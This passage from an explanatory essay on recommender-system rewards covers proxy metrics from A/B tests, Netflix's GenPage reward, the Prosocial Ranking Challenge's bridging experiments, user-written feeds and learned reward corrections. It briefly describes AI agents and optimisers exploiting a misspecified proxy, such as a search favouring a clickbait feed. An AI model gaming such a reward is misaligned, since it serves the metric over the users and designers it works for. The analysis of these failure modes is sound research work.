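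An invented example shows why. Across past tests, a change's true long-term effect has a correlation of 0.9 with its true effect on a satisfaction survey and 0.5 with its true effect on days visited, but survey results are six times as noisy as results for days visited. The last two columns give the correlation between the effect a test would record and the true long-term effect.

| Early measure | Correlation without noise | In a small test | In a test with 100 times as many users |
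|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Days visited | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The company should rely mostly on visits in the small test and on the survey in the large one.

The correlations are hard to estimate. If one test group happens to contain more keen users than the control group, every early and late measure will look good in that test. Over many tests, such chance differences can make a useless early measure seem to predict the outcome. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore first estimate the true effects in past tests, removing as much noise as they can, and then choose the mix. They report that their proxies compared well with several alternatives on a large set of tests from an industrial recommender.

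The method assumes that new tests resemble old ones. Engineers can break that assumption without meaning to. Once their bonuses or an AI agent's search depend on the chosen mix, the engineers or the agent will try changes that nobody had a reason to try before, and engineers can't tell from past tests whether the mix tracks the long-term effect of those changes.

### Netflix's reward

Netflix trains its recommender with a reward of this kind. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan et al., 2026) describes a system that turns each user's response to each homepage title into a number. A series that someone watches in one night earns more than a film they watch for ten minutes, and a title they start and abandon earns a negative reward. Netflix uses A/B tests to tune these numbers so that they align with long-term satisfaction.

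GenPage is a single model that generates the whole Netflix homepage, replacing a chain of separate rankers. In a two-week test, the best version raised the engagement metric that Netflix uses for launch decisions by 0.24%, one of the company's largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. It also caused unintended changes in the mix of titles people saw, including the balance of new and established titles and of series and films. Wang and colleagues suspect that the new model personalises more precisely and so exposes parts of the old system, such as the reward, that don't yet suit it. If so, the reward may need retuning when a stronger recommender replaces the one it was tuned for.

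The version in that test learned the value of each title separately. Netflix is also trying reinforcement learning on whole pages but has not yet launched it. A reward model predicts the reward a page would earn, and a KL penalty keeps the recommender's pages close to those Netflix already shows, where the prediction is most reliable. In offline tests the pages became more varied, although variety wasn't part of the objective. The predicted reward rose too, but Wang and colleagues call this evaluation largely circular because the same reward model trained the recommender and scored it.

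Like YouTube's watch time, this reward can count a night of viewing as a success even if the viewer regrets it. Long-term tests would detect this only if regret eventually changed what people do on Netflix.

### Scoring the posts themselves

A feed can also rank posts by what they contain. *Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. One simple version scores a post by the lower of the two sides' ratings. If Democrats would rate an attack on Republicans 5 out of 5 and Republicans would rate it 1, the post's average is 3 but its bridging score is 1. A report on a new hospital that one side rates 3 and the other rates 4 has a bridging score of 3.

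The platform needs either ratings from both sides or a classifier that predicts them, and the classifier is the weak point. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, planned to reward comments for "nuance", but dropped the plan after finding that their classifier mostly responded to length. If a platform had used that classifier, creators would soon have learned to write longer. Other qualities on their list, such as compassion and personal stories, are easy to imitate in a misleading post.

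Stray and colleagues ran the largest independent test of such rankings so far. They recruited American adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, and asked them to install a browser extension. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five algorithms. When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the first batch of posts, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which could reorder them, remove some or add others before the participant saw them. The study lasted six months around the 2024 presidential election.

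| Algorithm | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that went against party stereotypes, such as a conservative praising a Democrat |
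| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 reliable and politically varied outlets, up to 15% of the feed |

The main outcome was *affective polarisation*, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. The experience index combines four questions about each platform, asking whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen something they thought was bad for the world. Effects on both are in standard deviations. An asterisk marks $p < 0.05$.

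| Algorithm | Polarisation | Experience index | Facebook, minutes per day | X, minutes per day | Reddit, minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
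| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

### How good was the result?

The algorithms reduced polarisation only slightly. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties averaged about 40 points on a 100-point scale, and the algorithms reduced it by about 1.5. Stray and colleagues compare this with two and a half years of the usual rise in American polarisation. The 1.5-point figure is less certain than the result for the index that includes it, because it meets only the looser threshold of $p < 0.1$. The researchers had also registered ten main outcomes in advance, so one result of this strength could be luck. All five algorithms had effects in the same direction, but they shared one control group, so their results weren't independent.

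People also reported a worse balance of good and bad experiences, so it's hard to call the change an improvement without a downside. The index combines the two, so it doesn't show which changed. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the drop. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that this may be because the team had no chance to refine the algorithms with users first, or because more news about the other side is depressing. Moving bridging posts up and toxic ones down is the best candidate for an improvement without this downside, because it reduced polarisation and had no significant effect on experience. But the study was too small to show that it was better than the others.

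The effect on time spent depended on the platform. Participants spent an extra 0.32 minutes a day on X, an increase of about a tenth on their average of roughly 3 minutes. They spent about 7% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Reddit. Total time on the three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes a day, again only at $p < 0.1$. The increase on X suggests that its existing ranking didn't maximise time spent, and therefore that some platforms can reduce polarisation without losing business.

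The combined time figures are hard to interpret as the effect of all five algorithms. They are almost identical to the figures for the two "Uprank Bridging" algorithms alone. A simple average of all five would give an increase on X of only 0.13 minutes, although combined estimates needn't equal a simple average.

The researchers detected no change in well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other party's support for it. Even Add News, which they designed to increase knowledge of the news, had no significant effect on it. They also put a survey question into people's feeds each week, but the published analysis includes only about 10,800 answers, little more than one per participant, and shows no significant effects.

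Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the last survey. People dropped out at similar rates across groups, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but those who stayed may not be typical. The algorithms also started at different times, and three of them had been changing Facebook feeds for less than three months when the last survey began. Stray and colleagues say users take about that long to adjust to a new ranking.

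The extension worked only on computers, although most people read social media on their phones. This probably made the effect on polarisation smaller. Some of the time that participants stopped spending on Facebook may also have moved to their phones, where the researchers couldn't record it.

The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking, because creators would then have a reason to write less divisive posts. Creators might do that, but they would also have a reason to imitate whatever the classifier rewards. The experiment had only a few thousand participants, which gave creators no reason to do either, so it couldn't test how easily people would game these algorithms. Some of the team are now building feeds of this kind for the social network Bluesky.

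### Other experiments on polarisation

The closest earlier experiment is by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. For ten days they re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people, using a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and showed some participants more of these posts and others fewer. Stray and colleagues put the effect at 2.1 points on the 100-point scale. Seeing more of these posts also immediately made people sadder and angrier. Ten days is too short to tell whether the effect lasts, but its size is similar to the later result.

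Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on polarisation. Researchers working with Meta switched some users to a chronological feed, and in other tests reduced reshared posts, showed less from politically like-minded sources or removed political ads. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks its results differ because it tested different algorithms. A chronological feed doesn't select for posts that both sides would value, and showing people more from the other side can mean showing them more of its attacks. The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the combined effect in the newer study could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 0.05 standard deviations. The earlier experiments could rule out an effect that small only if they were precise enough to detect it.

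### Letting users write the rules

One way to make a ranking maximise what the user wants is to ask the user to describe it. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people find this surprisingly hard, and calls the difficulty an "articulation gap". For example, someone who asks for a funny feed may not have thought about how much sarcasm they can tolerate until they see too much of it.

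Popowski and colleagues asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered a language model's interview questions about the feed's purpose, the topics it should include and the kinds of post that would help or spoil it. The others got similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone. Another language model used each description to pick and rank real Bluesky posts.

Of the people who had the interview, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the old one and 23% were neutral. Among those who revised alone, preferences split almost evenly. The interview therefore helped, and people didn't find it significantly more tiring or frustrating. But the study compared the new feed with people's own first attempt, not with an engagement-ranked feed, and didn't follow them for months to see whether they kept using what they had asked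 for.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a feed that users adjust with sliders instead of an interview. A language model labels each post for 19 basic values, such as caring and achievement, and users set how much of each they want to see. Pairs of posts appeared in the same order in this feed and the engagement feed about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In blind tests with 141 and 250 people, participants could recognise which feed reflected their values. This was harder when they set several values at once, probably because the feed had to compromise between them. Being able to recognise the feed doesn't show that participants were better off with it.

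User control depends on people taking the time to adjust settings, which most won't do. Creators can game it by filling posts with the words and attitudes that many users request in their descriptions. Milli and colleagues' re-ranked feeds also suggested that giving people what they ask for may do little for those they disagree with.

### Correcting a reward instead of replacing it

Designers who already have a roughly sensible score may prefer to fix its mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, which earlier served as an example of regular updating, keeps the hand-written reward and adds a learned correction $g$:

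$$\hat r = r_{\text{proxy}} + g.$$

A person compares two runs, and the method assumes that the chance of preferring run 1 increases with $\hat r(1) - \hat r(2)$. It then picks the $g$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{choices}} + \lambda_1\,\overline{\big[g(1)^2 + g(2)^2\big]}_{\text{right}} + \lambda_2\,\overline{\big[g(\text{preferred})^2\big]}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The first term is small when the corrected reward agrees with the person's choices. The second keeps the correction small where the original ranking was right, and the third favours lowering the worse run's score where that ranking was wrong.

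The three-feed example shows why the last term matters. Feed A, the reference, has a proxy score of 5, and feed B, the clickbait feed, has a score of 9. A person compares them and prefers A. Both corrections in the table make the reward agree with that preference.

| Correction | Feed A | Feed B | Feed C | Feed with the highest score | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | 7 | B | 2 |
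| Raise A by 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | A | 6 |
| Lower B by 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 | C | 9 |

Lowering B's score removes the exploit and lets a strong search find C. Raising A's score instead rewards everything the old feed did and leaves the user with that feed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a similar problem in their experiments. When they used only the first term, the corrected reward gave too much credit to the reference policy's poor actions, and training became less stable.

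The method reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ over time, so that enough comparisons can outweigh the guess that the original reward's errors are mostly overestimates. It also worked in a diabetes simulation where this guess was wrong. There, the original reward gave too much weight to the cost of treatment and penalised policies that were good for patients.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once a new round of corrections no longer changes the policy, the policy is at least as good as the reference. The proof requires perfectly consistent judgements and a comparison of every possible pair of runs, and a policy that meets this guarantee can still be poor if the reference is poor. In the experiments, the method beat the reference in all four simulated tasks. But when they trained for longer on the corrected reward in the diabetes task, the results eventually got worse. The comparisons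 had covered only the behaviour that earlier training had reached. Applying the method to a feed would be harder still, since a person would have to compare two whole months of posts and their effects.

### Which repairs remove the error

If the only error in an engagement score is a weight, changing that weight can remove the misspecification. Fixing the other errors depends on new measurements, which can also be wrong.

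| Error in the score | Repair aimed at it | What the repair takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Missing attribute | Classifiers for content; a learned correction | The classifier or judge still recognises the attribute when creators or the system try to fake it |
| Wrong weight | User controls; a learned correction | People know what they want, and the designers agree to serve it |
| Biased measurement | Surveys | Respondents are typical and can judge what the question asks |
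| Wrong time horizon | Surrogate indices; measures chosen from past tests | Early behaviour predicts the later outcome for new kinds of change too |

So most of these repairs replace one proxy with another. The new proxy can still be a large improvement, as it was for the recommender whose original proxy left out some goals, even when those goals got only half the right weight.

A team is more likely to notice a new proxy's faults if it keeps some measure out of training. Suppose a platform ranks by predicted survey answers and also surveys a random sample of readers about the feed they actually got. If the predicted score rises from 80 to 90 while the real answers fall from 80 to 70, the ranking is favouring posts that the model overrates. Netflix's researchers suggest a similar check, using a separate reward model only for evaluation. The survey becomes a weaker check each time the team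 uses it to choose between versions, because choosing the version with the best results also optimises for the survey.
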